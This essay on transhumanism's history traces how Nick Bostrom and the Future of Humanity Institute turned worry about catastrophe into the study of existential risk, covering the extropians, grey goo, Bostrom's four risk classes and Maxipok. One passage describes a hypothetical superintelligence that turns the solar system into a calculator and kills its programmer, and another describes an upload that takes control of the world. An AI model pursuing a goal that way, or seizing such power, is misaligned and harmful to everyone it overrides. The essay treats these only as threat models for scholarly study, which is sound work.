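# Transhumanism and the Future of Humanity Institute's Work on Existential Risk

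## Transhumanism and its organisations before the Future of Humanity Institute

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, disease and ordinary intelligence. The transhumanist movement took its present shape in California in the late 1980s and spread through email lists in the 1990s. One member, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford from 2005 to 2024. Some transhumanists already worried that the technologies they hoped for might kill everyone, and Bostrom and his colleagues turned that worry into an academic field. Its central term is existential risk, meaning a risk that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically cut its potential.

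A posthuman is a possible future being whose capacities go far beyond those of any present human. A person might become one through drugs, gene therapy or implants. A mind copied from a brain into a computer, a process transhumanists call uploading, might also count as posthuman. Human enhancement means using drugs, genetics or devices to raise capacities above the normal rather than to treat illness. A drug that restores a dementia patient's memory is a treatment, but the same drug is an enhancement if a healthy student takes it to remember more than students ordinarily can.

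Transhumanists' definitions of their movement differ on whether it includes studying the dangers of technology. Max More's *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* repeats a definition he first gave in 1990, in which transhumanism covers philosophies of life that seek to continue and accelerate the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form through science and technology. Bostrom's *The Transhumanist FAQ* (2003), the movement's best-known collective text, gives a two-part definition. It describes transhumanism as a movement that considers it possible and desirable to improve the human condition fundamentally, and also as the study of the promises and potential dangers of the technologies that would make this possible. Read literally, the second part includes research on how advanced technology could destroy humanity, whether or not the researcher wants to become posthuman.

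AI had a place in the movement from early on. In *Transhumanism* (2022), the anthropologist Abou Farman attributes this to transhumanism being, at its core, more about the mind than the body. Transhumanists tend to believe that a mind is fundamentally information, so it could in principle run on a computer as well as on a brain. Anyone who believes this will find it plausible that minds could be uploaded and that machines could come to think better than people. Farman's account fits some transhumanists better than others, since many mainly wanted to live longer.

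### Forerunners

*Cosmos-Politanism* (Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier, 2024) starts its history of transhumanism with two socialist scientists in Britain after the First World War. The geneticist J.B.S. Haldane argued in *Daedalus* (1924) that biology would let humanity take control of its own evolution, and predicted that embryos would one day grow outside the womb. Five years later the crystallographer J.D. Bernal imagined people replacing their organs with machine parts, linking their brains electrically into near-immortal group minds and settling in hollowed-out asteroids. Haldane, who had come back from the war, was already concerned with humanity's survival, which he thought required it to "adjust its morality to its powers".

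The biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, gave transhumanism its name. His essay "Transhumanism" appeared in 1957, although Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) dates the word to thirty years earlier. Huxley wrote that the human species could transcend itself as a whole. His essay is about the inner life and the techniques of spiritual development he wanted, and as Farman points out, it doesn't mention machines or space travel. Haldane, Bernal and Huxley all favoured some form of eugenics, which later critics have held against transhumanism.

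The word "transhumanism" had little connection to any organised group until Americans interested in immortality adopted a similar term. Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher, proposed in the 1960s that people should have their bodies frozen at death in the hope that later medicine could revive them, a practice known as cryonics. In 1972 he wrote of "transhumanity" as a goal. The Iranian-American writer Fereidoun Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, taught futurism in New York and Los Angeles and predicted limitless solar energy, the end of nations and the abolition of death. Bell and Taillandier describe a political shift from the interwar writers, who expected scientific planning to replace capitalism, to FM-2030, who hoped computer networks would make government unnecessary. A later group turned these ideas into a movement.

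### The extropians

In 1988 Max More and Tom W. Bell, two students at the University of Southern California, started a magazine called *Extropy*. More had arrived from Britain as Max O'Connor, and Bell often wrote as Tom Morrow. They used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. They later founded the Extropy Institute and helped run the Extropians mailing list, which became the place where transhumanists in America and Europe met. Before this, people had organised around single causes such as cryonics, space settlement or nanotechnology, and the extropians persuaded many of them that they were working on the same thing.

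More set out extropian beliefs in a series of "extropian principles". The first in the later versions was perpetual progress: extropians should seek more intelligence, longer life and the removal of limits, with no final state at which to stop. Other principles covered self-transformation, rational thinking, intelligent technology, an open society and optimism. In *What is Transhumanism?* (1998), Bostrom described this "dynamic optimism" as the belief that people can usually get good results, but only through hard effort and smart choices.

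Extropian politics were mostly libertarian. Max More drew on Nietzsche, the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand, and regarded the free market as the most efficient way for people to coordinate. According to Bell and Taillandier, some extropians would have kept a minimal state to handle money and policing, but most wanted private firms to take over even defence, with contracts replacing law. Since existing states were unlikely to agree, extropians looked for places outside their reach. More believed space settlements would suit a utopia better than Earth. Bell proposed Extropia, a floating community in international waters that would join similar communities in a loose alliance with free trade and offshore banking. Extropians expected rational cooperation to emerge by itself once coercion stopped.

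The group's members disagreed about how far libertarianism defined it. The first Transhumanist FAQ, which appeared in February 1999, said that extropians sided with libertarians on many issues. The artist Natasha Vita-More, who sat on the Extropy Institute's advisory council, objected, writing that she was not a libertarian. Bostrom replied on the list in *Re: The FAQ is completed!* (1999), offering to substitute a line from the extropians' own FAQ. This was a small concession, since the line called extropians "close kin to the libertarians". The exchange suggests that libertarian views were prevalent in the group but not required for membership.

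Several people who matter to the later history passed through this circle:

- Anders Sandberg, a Swede with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, was especially interested in uploading.
- Robin Hanson, an economist, proposed "idea futures", markets in which people would bet on disputed scientific and technological claims.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American who had left school to teach himself, wrote about AI and often corresponded with Bostrom.
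- Vita-More had worked with FM-2030 in California and, according to the Lifeboat Foundation, a group that campaigns on technological dangers, first conceived a *Transhumanist Manifesto* in 1983.
- James Hughes, a sociologist, came to prominence slightly later, as head of the organisation that Bostrom helped to found and as the main advocate of a democratic transhumanism with public regulation and equal access.

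### The World Transhumanist Association

Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+, in 1998, while Bostrom was finishing a doctorate at the London School of Economics. Pearce's own aim was to abolish suffering. He argued that drugs and genetic engineering could replace all painful experience with degrees of pleasure, a project he called paradise-engineering.

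One of their two main reasons for wanting a new body was to "bring transhumanism to academic respectability", a phrase that Bell and Taillandier quote. The extropian scene of cryonics contracts, adopted surnames and floating free-trade zones would not achieve that. The association's members set up the *Journal of Transhumanism* and held conferences.

They also wanted room for people who were not libertarians. In a later post to the Extropians list about rebuilding the Extropy FAQ, Bostrom said that transhumanism as such recommended no particular politics and that its adherents included liberals, social democrats, libertarians and greens. Some in the association felt closer to secular humanism than to the "Californian spirit" of the extropians. A movement that rejects the state has few tools against a technology that could let a single careless laboratory kill everyone, while the association's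 members were at least free to propose regulation or treaties.

Farman seems to be mistaken in writing that the new association grew out of the dissolution of the Extropy Institute. The institute was still active at the time, and Bostrom went on using the Extropians list to draft and announce the association's main text. The two are better seen as separate groups with many of the same people.

Transhumanists agreed that posthumans would be a good thing, but they had different ideas about how posthumans would come about. Taillandier, in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, studied transhumanist writing on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field). She found that some writers relied on individuals' freedom to remake themselves, others on the market's ability to organise scattered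 knowledge, and others on rationally adding up everybody's interests over the long run. The last approach leads most directly to a concern with extinction, because nearly all of that total would be lost if humanity ended early.

### Fear of catastrophe before 2001

The concern was much older than *Existential Risks* (2002), the paper in which Bostrom named it and set out a theory of it. The paper appeared in the association's journal, by then renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.

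In his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described molecular nanotechnology, machines that would build things atom by atom. Some of these machines, called "assemblers", could make almost any chemically possible object, including copies of themselves. Self-copying would make the technology cheap, but it also frightened Drexler. If one assembler took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, and every copy did the same, there would be about 68 billion of them after ten hours, or 36 doublings. Drexler calculated that they would outweigh the Earth in under two days if the raw material lasted. A replicator that could feed on living matter might therefore consume the biosphere before anybody could respond. People came to call this the "grey goo" problem.

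Drexler expected that a country which renounced nanotechnology would leave it to others, and he wanted responsible democracies to develop it first and prepare defences in advance. The Foresight Institute, which he co-founded as the book came out, aimed to secure the benefits of the new technologies and to avoid harm from careless or malicious use. By 2004 grey goo had been the standard example of technological extinction for most of two decades, but Drexler had come to think that people had taken the accident scenario too far. That year he and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that nanotechnological manufacturing did not need free-roaming replicators, and the Foresight Institute's press release, *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), referred to an "overactive fear".

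Its influence is plain in Bostrom's early writing. *What is Transhumanism?* lists things that technology might bring, including superintelligent machines, lifelong happiness, space colonies, very long lives and "extinction of intelligent life". Bostrom wrote that the risks were as enormous as the potential benefits, and gave the example of terrorists obtaining nanotechnology before anyone has built a defence. He added that adequate defence might be impossible, because in a world with nanotechnology the attacker could have a decisive advantage. This is a serious objection to Drexler's plan, which depends on defenders being able to win if they start early enough.

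The list's entry on superintelligence describes machines that might arrive within a few decades and would outclass the best human brains in everything from science to social skills, but it includes no warning about them. The surviving text is a slightly revised version from 2001, so it may not match exactly what Bostrom wrote three years earlier. Still, it gives little sign that AI would become the main worry.

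Work on the Transhumanist FAQ was under way by July 1998, when Bostrom invited members of the Extropians list to draft answers in a post headed *FAQ: General questions*. One of the questions was about dangers, and he credited it to a suggestion by another contributor, Michael Nielsen. The finished document ran to more than 15,000 words, with contributions from at least 50 people. Kathryn Aegis edited it, and Sandberg wrote some of the answers. Announcing the text in *The FAQ is completed!* (1999), Bostrom explained that many of the questions were really objections, and that he did not want to evade the good ones with clever rhetoric. If opponents had a point, he thought transhumanists should incorporate it into their own thinking and so have "one vulnerable spot less" next time.

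This meant conceding a lot about catastrophe. Bell and Taillandier quote the 1999 text on "species-destroying scenarios" involving future AI or nanotechnology, and summarise its reasoning. People have survived many wars and natural disasters and learned from them, but nobody can learn from an event that kills everyone. Trial and error, which is how societies have handled most new technologies, therefore fails in this case. The argument was particularly awkward for extropians, because their confidence in markets and spontaneous order rested on people experimenting and others learning from the failures, which is possible only if someone survives.

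Members of the list had different ideas of danger. In August 1999 they held a long discussion of "present dangers to transhumanism", and Aegis posted a summary, *Present Dangers -- the list thus far* (1999). The first items in her summary were about publicity. Transhumanism was reaching the public, so its enthusiasts would have to back up their claims about nanotechnology with real science and learn to deal with journalists. Sandberg wanted more studies of the pros and cons of transhumanist ideas, so that outsiders would not take transhumanists for "naive technophiles".

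Bostrom thought this missed the point made by another member, den Otter, that the technologies themselves might be dangerous. In a post of 31 August 1999, *Re: >H RE: Present dangers to transhumanism*, he wrote that people who thought only about spreading their ideas were not serious about what ought to be "one half of transhumanism: anticipating and averting threats". He argued that transhumanists should stop seeing themselves as supporters of technology in general. They supported certain options that technology might offer, such as longer life, and could want those while still being very worried about the rest. He proposed that they first separate true threats, such as destructive nanotechnology and malicious AI, from the small or imaginary ones that troubled the public, such as cloning and genetically modified food, and then discuss strategy. He thought the Foresight Institute had managed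 this for nanotechnology, but that transhumanists had some way to go.

I would not read too much into a single message, but it already contains a fair part of the later research programme and names AI as a threat. It also bears on why transhumanists studied risk. The movement wanted respectability and so had an obvious interest in looking responsible, and Sandberg's remark shows that its members knew this. Bostrom was arguing against studying risk for that reason, to an audience that was mostly friendly to technology and did not need reassurance.

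The most widely read warning from outside the movement was "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000 by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy took the transhumanists' forecasts seriously, including Drexler's nanotechnology and the intelligent machines predicted by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, but he drew the opposite conclusion from them. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would need mainly knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities that in practice only governments have had. Because the products of these newer technologies could also copy themselves, small groups or even individuals could do damage on a scale previously limited to states. Joy doubted that defences would help, since a nanotechnological shield strong enough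 to work would itself endanger the biosphere. He thought the only option left was "relinquishment", in which scientists would give up the most dangerous lines of research and the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

Transhumanists could not dismiss Joy as someone who failed to understand the technology, and several of them had been making his factual claims for years. They disputed whether relinquishment could work and whether it would do more harm than good. Max More replied with an essay, "Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future", and a few years later proposed the proactionary principle, a rule that the harms of restricting a technology must be weighed as seriously as the harms of allowing it. Bostrom, by contrast, wrote in a September 2001 postscript to *What is Transhumanism?* that his attention had shifted towards obstacles and downsides, and that planning to minimise the risks of destructive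 technology was "a central concern".

### The institute at Oxford

By 2003 Bostrom had a postdoctoral fellowship in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Tom Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) recounts what followed. James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology and then become a futurist, was planning to fund research on the future at the university. Bostrom heard of this from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made his case to the university's development office. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small portion funded the Future of Humanity Institute, enough for a few people for three years. Sandberg, one of the first researchers Bostrom hired, started work in January 2006, and Drexler joined later.

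The institute closed on 16 April 2024, after 19 years. A four-paragraph statement replaced its website, and in it the staff referred to "increasing administrative headwinds" from the Faculty of Philosophy.

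## Bostrom's case that transhumanists should put existential risk first

Bostrom set out the argument behind most of the Future of Humanity Institute's later work in *Existential Risks* (2002), three years before the institute opened. He wrote the paper while teaching philosophy at Yale, and first tried the argument on people who already expected radical technology. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a notice on the Foresight Institute's website, he described a draft as a "beefed-up" version of a talk he had just given at a Foresight gathering, and suggested that the draft might become a Foresight white paper.

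The paper instead came out in March 2002 in the World Transhumanist Association's journal. Oxford's catalogue lists it as peer-reviewed, though referees from the movement were probably easier to persuade that posthumans are possible than other referees would have been. Bostrom also thanked people outside the movement for discussions, including Bill Joy, though he did not share Joy's conclusion about giving up dangerous research.

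### A definition in two halves

Bostrom defines existential risks as those that are both global in scope and terminal in intensity. Scope is how many people a risk affects, and intensity is how badly it affects each of them. A stolen car is a personal risk, a recession in one country is local, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global. He calls all three endurable because people can recover from them or find ways of coping. A terminal risk would annihilate its victims or irreversibly cripple them, so badly that they lose most of their potential to live as they aspire to. A life sentence in prison is terminal for one person, even though the prisoner stays alive, and genocide is terminal for a people.

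Bostrom formally defines an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. If every human being gradually and willingly became posthuman, our species would end without an existential disaster, because the definition refers to intelligent life rather than to *Homo sapiens*. The part about lost potential covers futures in which people survive, perhaps in large numbers and for a very long time, but can never achieve what they might have.

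The word "permanently" excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom therefore counts a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years, as endurable on the global scale, though he adds that endurable does not mean acceptable. He also writes that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the two world wars and AIDS were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Many readers will find that repellent, but it follows from his method. He ranks disasters by their effect on the whole future of intelligent life, and as far as anyone can tell, those disasters did not change where humanity could end up.

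Bostrom uses probability in a subjective sense, so whether something counts as a risk depends on what people know at the time. Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still calls the bomb's test the first man-made existential risk, because nobody could be sure at the time. For the same reason, he includes scenarios that he can't show to be possible, such as an accelerator experiment that destroys the vacuum of space. Critics can fairly complain that this lets almost anything count as a risk. He would answer that people have to decide using their best current estimates, since they have nothing else to go on.

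### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes, with names inspired by T.S. Eliot's line about the world ending "Not with a bang but a whimper".

| Class | What happens | Place of posthumanity in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | A fairly sudden accident or deliberate act wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life | None |
| Crunch | Human life continues, but humanity permanently loses its chance of becoming posthuman | Never reached |
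| Shriek | A posthuman world arises, but it realises only an extremely narrow part of what is possible and desirable | Reached in a poor form |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation arises, then slowly and irrevocably loses nearly everything of value | Reached, then hollowed out |

His list of bangs runs roughly from most to least likely to cause extinction, although he offers the order only as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first, nuclear war second, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living third. A "badly programmed superintelligence" is fourth, ahead of engineered viruses. The accidental "grey goo" that had frightened Drexler's readers is sixth, since Bostrom thought responsible engineers could largely prevent it.

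The entry on superintelligence is a single short paragraph, but it contains an example that writers on AI have repeated in various forms ever since. People tell a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom describes the error as raising a subgoal to the status of a supergoal. For a human being, solving the problem is one aim among many and serves some wider purpose. If programmers make it the machine's only final goal, the machine has no reason to spare anything it could use for more calculation. It does exactly what its programmers asked, without malice or malfunction. For a fuller analysis, Bostrom referred readers to Yudkowsky's work on "Friendly AI". He thought robots of roughly human ability were very unlikely to exterminate humanity in a conventional war, the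 scenario common in the mass media.

Bostrom's main political example of a crunch is a world government that stops technological progress. A fundamentalist religious or ecological movement might take over the world, and with good enough surveillance or mind-control technology, it might never lose power. This would be an existential disaster even if nobody died early, because humanity would never reach a posthuman level. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs, and advised readers to keep them in mind without making them the main concern.

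As an example of a shriek, Bostrom imagines that scientists learn to upload a mind before anyone builds a human-level AI. The uploaded person thinks faster than a biological brain and uses this advantage to redesign their own mind, which makes them better at the next redesign. If this happens suddenly, one upload might reach superhuman intelligence while everyone else stays roughly the same, and could then stop anyone else from uploading. The posthuman world would reflect the preferences of that one egoist. A small group that controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals could produce much the same result.

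Three of these four classes make sense only in relation to posthumanity, which Bostrom defines in a footnote as a society of technologically highly enhanced beings that we might one day become. He also treats a posthuman world as the measure of success, proposing to estimate "our chances of creating a posthuman world" by adding up the probabilities of the various disasters and subtracting the total from one. Under this method, a future in which people avoid every catastrophe but remain human forever does not count as a success. Someone who is not a transhumanist might still be able to keep his definition of existential risk, but in 2002 Bostrom made no attempt to separate it from transhumanism.

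The classes are also less distinct than they look, mainly because of superintelligence. Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence among both the bangs and the shrieks. In another footnote he considers a machine that holds humanity back forever, and concludes that this would be a shriek unless the machine were too limited to count as "some form of posthumanity" itself. That fits poorly with his own definition, since nobody becomes the machine. The calculating device raises a similar difficulty. It is intelligent and originated on Earth, so on a literal reading Earth-originating intelligent life has survived. The outcome is plainly terrible, but it fits the definition more securely as lost potential than as extinction. The definition therefore needed its lost-potential half from the start to describe the danger from AI, even though that half can look like an optional extra for people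 with exotic hopes.

### Evolution as a slow disaster

Of the risks Bostrom called whimpers, evolution worried him most. He outlined the argument in an appendix to the 2002 paper and published the full version in 2004 as "The Future of Human Evolution". He offered the eleven-step outline as a "suggestive narrative", not a proof.

Bostrom begins by noting that humans evolve slowly because a generation takes at least about fifteen years. Uploads and machine minds could copy themselves almost at once wherever they had the resources, and could also modify themselves on purpose, so selection among them could work very quickly. Selection would favour the most productive, but the things people value, such as play, may not be the most productive activities. Bostrom calls those who spend some of their resources on such things "hobbyists".

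Hobbyists could lose out in two ways. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, and whatever a group reinvests doubles in each period. One group reinvests everything, while the hobbyists spend a tenth of their resources each period on things they enjoy and reinvest the rest. After 50 periods the hobbyists are enormously richer than when they began, but their share of all resources has fallen from a half to about half of one per cent. Bostrom thinks this is the better case, and that it would require nearly perfect enforcement of property rights, perhaps across interstellar distances. Without such enforcement, he fears that more efficient competitors would take the hobbyists' resources until no hobbyists were left. Those competitors might be clever and busy without being conscious.

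Bostrom argues that the survival of play and affection through human evolution does not guarantee that posthumans will keep them. Play presumably survived because it was useful to our ancestors, and what is useful among posthumans may not match what is valuable. He adds that our own history is weak evidence, because only a world in which evolution had produced creatures like us would contain anyone to ask the question. His argument shows that posthumans could lose play and affection, but it gives little indication of how likely that is, which would depend on facts about posthuman economies that nobody has.

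As a remedy, Bostrom suggests directing evolution, for instance by taxing people who have no hobbies. But a society that does not protect its hobbyists will eventually outcompete one that does. The protection would therefore work only under what he calls a singleton, a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, and could leave room for a wide variety of groups and individuals.

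This was a serious challenge to the extropians, who expected good order to arise spontaneously from free competition. Bostrom argued that free competition among posthumans could destroy everything that had made becoming posthuman attractive, even if nobody used force or made a mistake. But the institution he proposed as a remedy, which might save posthumans from a whimper, could cause one of the other disasters if it had the wrong values. A stable world government is also his leading example of a crunch, and a "repressive totalitarian global regime" is one of his shrieks.

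### How likely, and why experience does not help

Bostrom thought it would be "misguided" to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He set no time limit on this estimate, but he expected the greatest risks of the next century or two to come from advanced technology. He called the figure his "subjective opinion" and didn't calculate it from the individual risks, which he ranked without assigning numbers.

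Bostrom had some indirect arguments that do not depend on guessing the details of future technology. One starts from the absence of any sign of alien civilisations. Somewhere between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that visibly colonises space there must be at least one extremely improbable step, which Robin Hanson had called the Great Filter. This step may lie in our past, for example in the origin of life. Otherwise it lies ahead of us, and perhaps nearly every civilisation destroys itself once it reaches a certain level of technology. Bostrom therefore thought that finding independently evolved life on another planet would be bad news, since it would suggest that the early steps are easy. He admitted that what biologists knew was compatible with a filter in the past, and that we could therefore learn little from the argument about our own chances.

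Bostrom also argues that our survival so far is a poor guide to how safe we are, because only people whose ancestors survived are around to consider the question. Even if disasters had sterilised most planets like ours, we would still find ourselves on one of the exceptions.

These arguments support uncertainty better than they support the 25% figure, but Bostrom's conclusion does not depend on that figure. He wrote that even a probability of about 1% would deserve very serious attention because so much is at stake, and a sceptic who rejects his estimate would still have to explain why the true probability is far below 1%.

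In the 2002 paper, Bostrom adopts the FAQ's argument that trial and error fails against extinction. He concludes that people have to predict new threats and pay for prevention before any harm is visible, and that they can't rely on instincts and institutions that developed in response to smaller disasters. He concedes that a few risks are partial exceptions. For example, small asteroids strike the Earth often enough for scientists to estimate how often large ones do, but most of the serious risks have no smaller version to study.

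Bostrom also argues that reducing existential risk is a global public good, a kind of benefit that economists expect markets to provide too little of. Anyone who reduces the risk protects everyone, including people who contributed nothing, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. A libertarian extropian could not easily dismiss this argument as a socialist prejudice, since it relies on the assumption that people act in their own interest, which defenders of markets ordinarily share. The shortfall is worse because most of the people who would benefit belong to future generations and cannot yet pay or vote.

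### Maxipok

Bostrom derives from this a rule of thumb he calls Maxipok, "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. The reasoning relies on expected value, meaning the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability. Suppose that an okay future would contain 10,000 times as much value as the lives of everyone now alive. Lowering the risk of disaster by one percentage point would then be worth 100 times as much as all those lives. When the stakes are this high, even a small reduction in risk outweighs most other good works.

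The result depends on giving full weight to people who do not yet exist, and Bostrom notes that the size of the effect varies with how much one discounts future benefits. It also depends on somebody knowing how to lower the risk by a percentage point, which is a strong assumption for threats that nobody has seen.

Maxipok differs from maximin, an extremely cautious rule in decision theory under which people choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Bostrom points out that some risk of extinction remains whatever anyone does. The worst result is therefore much the same for every action, and under maximin we should enjoy ourselves while we can, "as if there were no tomorrow". Under Maxipok, the probability of disaster matters, so it still makes sense to reduce a risk that people cannot remove.

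Bostrom counts every okay outcome alike, so the rule gives no guidance on choosing between a good future and a much better one. He regards it as a way to set priorities, not an absolute principle, because there are moral aims besides preventing disaster. He wanted it partly to counter charity that mainly makes the giver feel good. He thought work on existential risk offers less of that satisfaction because its aim is rather abstract and the risks are not yet making any living creature suffer.

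Since an existential disaster includes every crunch and shriek, an "okay" outcome requires humanity not only to survive but also to keep its potential to become posthuman and to realise a good part of what posthumans could achieve.

### Changing the order instead of banning

Bostrom thought that banning technologies that could kill everyone would usually fail. When a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, some country or company will probably develop it, especially if it needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a few violators do limited damage, but a single violation of a ban on self-replicating machines that can live in the wild could kill everyone.

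Bostrom argued that people can influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies, and called this policy differential technological development. He argued that defences against hostile nanomachines should be in place before many independent powers can build such machines. In biology, he thought governments should pay for vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective gear, and delay the development and spread of biological weapons for as long as possible.

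With this idea, Bostrom sought a position between Joy, who would have given up whole lines of research, and the many extropians who would have let every technology develop as fast as people wanted. He wanted people to keep the technologies but choose the order in which to develop them. To choose well, they would need to know in advance which research will help attackers more than defenders, and Bostrom admitted that some advances help both equally. Someone would also need the power to slow others down, and he left a role for force against states that refused to cooperate.

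Bostrom's most surprising recommendation, given what he and the institute later became known for, was that superintelligence should come early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually. If it came before advanced nanotechnology, it could help design defences and shorten the period in which the world had dangerous replicators but no protection. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, except that it might help people reach superintelligence by uploading human minds. This reasoning assumes that the danger from superintelligence stays about the same whenever it arrives. If researchers could use extra years to learn how to give a machine the right goals, an early arrival would have a disadvantage that Bostrom left out of the comparison.

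Bostrom also recommended speeding up intelligence enhancement, information technology and surveillance. Transhumanists already wanted smarter people, so this part of his safety advice matched their existing wishes. The match is convenient enough to invite suspicion, but it is not by itself an objection. Bostrom conceded that smarter people can also be more effective villains and that dictators can misuse surveillance. He hoped for a system in which citizens could also monitor the authorities.

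### Security as a condition of the transhumanist project

Bostrom's 2002 paper mostly addresses humanity in general. *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) explains why the same concern should matter to transhumanists in particular.

Bostrom gives transhumanism one core value, the opportunity to explore the transhuman and posthuman realms. He argues from human limits. Just as chimpanzees cannot understand human philosophy or ambition, we may be unable to understand the thoughts and relationships open to a posthuman. Human ways of living are probably a tiny part of what is possible, and some of the others may be extremely valuable.

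A reader might object that this would require us to give up our own values for those of strangers. Bostrom replies with the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it, were you perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. On this view, some posthuman goods may already be our values, even though we can't yet appreciate them. The argument supports finding out whether posthuman life contains anything precious, but it can't show that it does. Bostrom claims only that this is a serious possibility.

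Bostrom sets three conditions for the transhumanist project: global security, technological progress and wide access. He calls global security "the most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement of the transhumanist project", because nobody will ever explore anything if intelligent life dies out or permanently loses its potential. He therefore considers existential disaster the one kind of catastrophe that people must avoid "at any cost".

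Wide access, by contrast, is a reason to move quickly. Bostrom thinks that everybody, including people alive now, should ideally have the chance to become posthuman. About 150,000 people die every day without that chance, so other things being equal he wants progress to be as fast as possible. He argues that it would be wrong to replace the whole human population, even instantly and painlessly, with six billion new but very similar people, because "Human beings are not disposable". For the same reason, it would not be enough for posthumans to flourish after everyone now living had died.

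The essay gives a strong reason for haste, but Bostrom treats the reason for care as stronger by calling only security nonnegotiable. He doesn't say how many deaths from ageing a given reduction in risk would justify. He took up that calculation in "Astronomical Waste", published the same year.

### What the movement adopted

Two versions of the movement's shared statement of beliefs, eleven years apart, give some idea of how far other transhumanists came to agree with Bostrom. Bostrom (1998) posted the earlier version, a seven-point draft titled *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, to the Extropians list on 27 March 1998. Its third point was that people are more likely to benefit from new technology if they are open to it than if they try to ban it. The draft mentioned extinction only once, at the end of the fifth point. That point first warned that it would be tragic to lose the benefits of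 technology through "ill-motivated technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions", then added that "on the other hand" it would also be tragic if a disaster or a war involving advanced technologies made intelligent life extinct.

A subscriber replied to Bostrom that the phrase "on the other hand" made this point sound reasonable, but also made it more a policy stance than a statement of principle. Bostrom agreed that the same criticism applied to the whole text and suggested calling it a declaration. Within two weeks, Bostrom (1998) announced a version under the new name in *Transhumanist Declaration*, saying it would "have to do for now". In the same message he proposed a one-sentence explanation of transhumanism for use in conversation, and it did not mention danger.

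*The Transhumanist Declaration*, by Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998), went through several revisions before the board of Humanity+ adopted an eight-point text in March 2009. The third point is now entirely about serious risks, "especially from the misuse of new technologies", and includes a warning that some realistic scenarios lead to the loss of most or even all of what we value. In its fifth point, the Declaration calls for urgent and heavily funded work on several aims, the first of which is reducing existential risks. Unlike the 1998 draft, it also mentions moral responsibilities towards future generations. It no longer includes the attack on technophobia or the argument against bans.

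Bostrom's vocabulary and much of his concern had therefore become official, but his view that existential risk should come first had not. The 2009 text lists existential risk in the same sentence as preserving life and health, relieving grave suffering and improving foresight and wisdom, and gives it no priority over them, so a transhumanist who devoted everything to life extension could consistently sign it.

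A declaration is also weak evidence of what people do. In 2005, *A History of Transhumanist Thought* described reducing existential risk as "a central preoccupation for some transhumanists", and Bostrom named Drexler, Yudkowsky and himself as examples. But the general idea met little open resistance. Max More and Tom Bell, the founders of extropianism, are among the 22 people whom Humanity+ credits with the original declaration, and More has written that transhumanism does not entail belief in "a future free of dangers and downsides". Groups with very different beliefs have also adopted the wording. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Humanity+ and the Transhumanist Declaration* presents the declaration as one of the association's two official position documents.

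### The most to gain and the most to lose

Together, Bostrom's writings give transhumanists an argument for putting existential risk first that requires no change in their values. They believe that the posthuman future could be far better than anything people have known, and if they are right, losing it would be far worse than most people suppose. Someone who cares only about their own grandchildren also has a strong reason to prevent extinction, but transhumanists stand to lose the posthuman future as well. The technologies that lead to that future are among the most likely to destroy it. Transhumanists had argued for years that these technologies would be powerful, and if they expected nanotechnology to cure ageing, they had reason to take its dangers seriously too.

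Bostrom's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that worrying about catastrophe betrays the transhumanist hope. An extropian can dispute the size of the risk or doubt that governments would reduce it, but it is much harder to accept the hope and not care whether anyone survives to fulfil it.

But the same premise makes permanent restraint a catastrophe. Suppose humanity followed Joy's advice, gave up the dangerous technologies for good, and lived in peace and reasonable comfort for a million years. On Bostrom's definition, this would be an existential disaster because humanity would have permanently lost its chance of becoming posthuman. He accepts this implication, writes that a failure to develop technological civilisation would itself be a crunch, and concludes that without technology our chances of avoiding existential risk would be "nil".

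That conclusion is true mainly because of how Bostrom defines his terms. He had a better argument in the same paper. A body a kilometre or more across hits the Earth about once every half a million years, and one several times larger could wipe out humanity if people had no rockets to deflect it. This gives even someone with no interest in posthumans a reason to want advanced technology, but only for asteroid defences. It doesn't show that a long-lived human civilisation would be a disaster.

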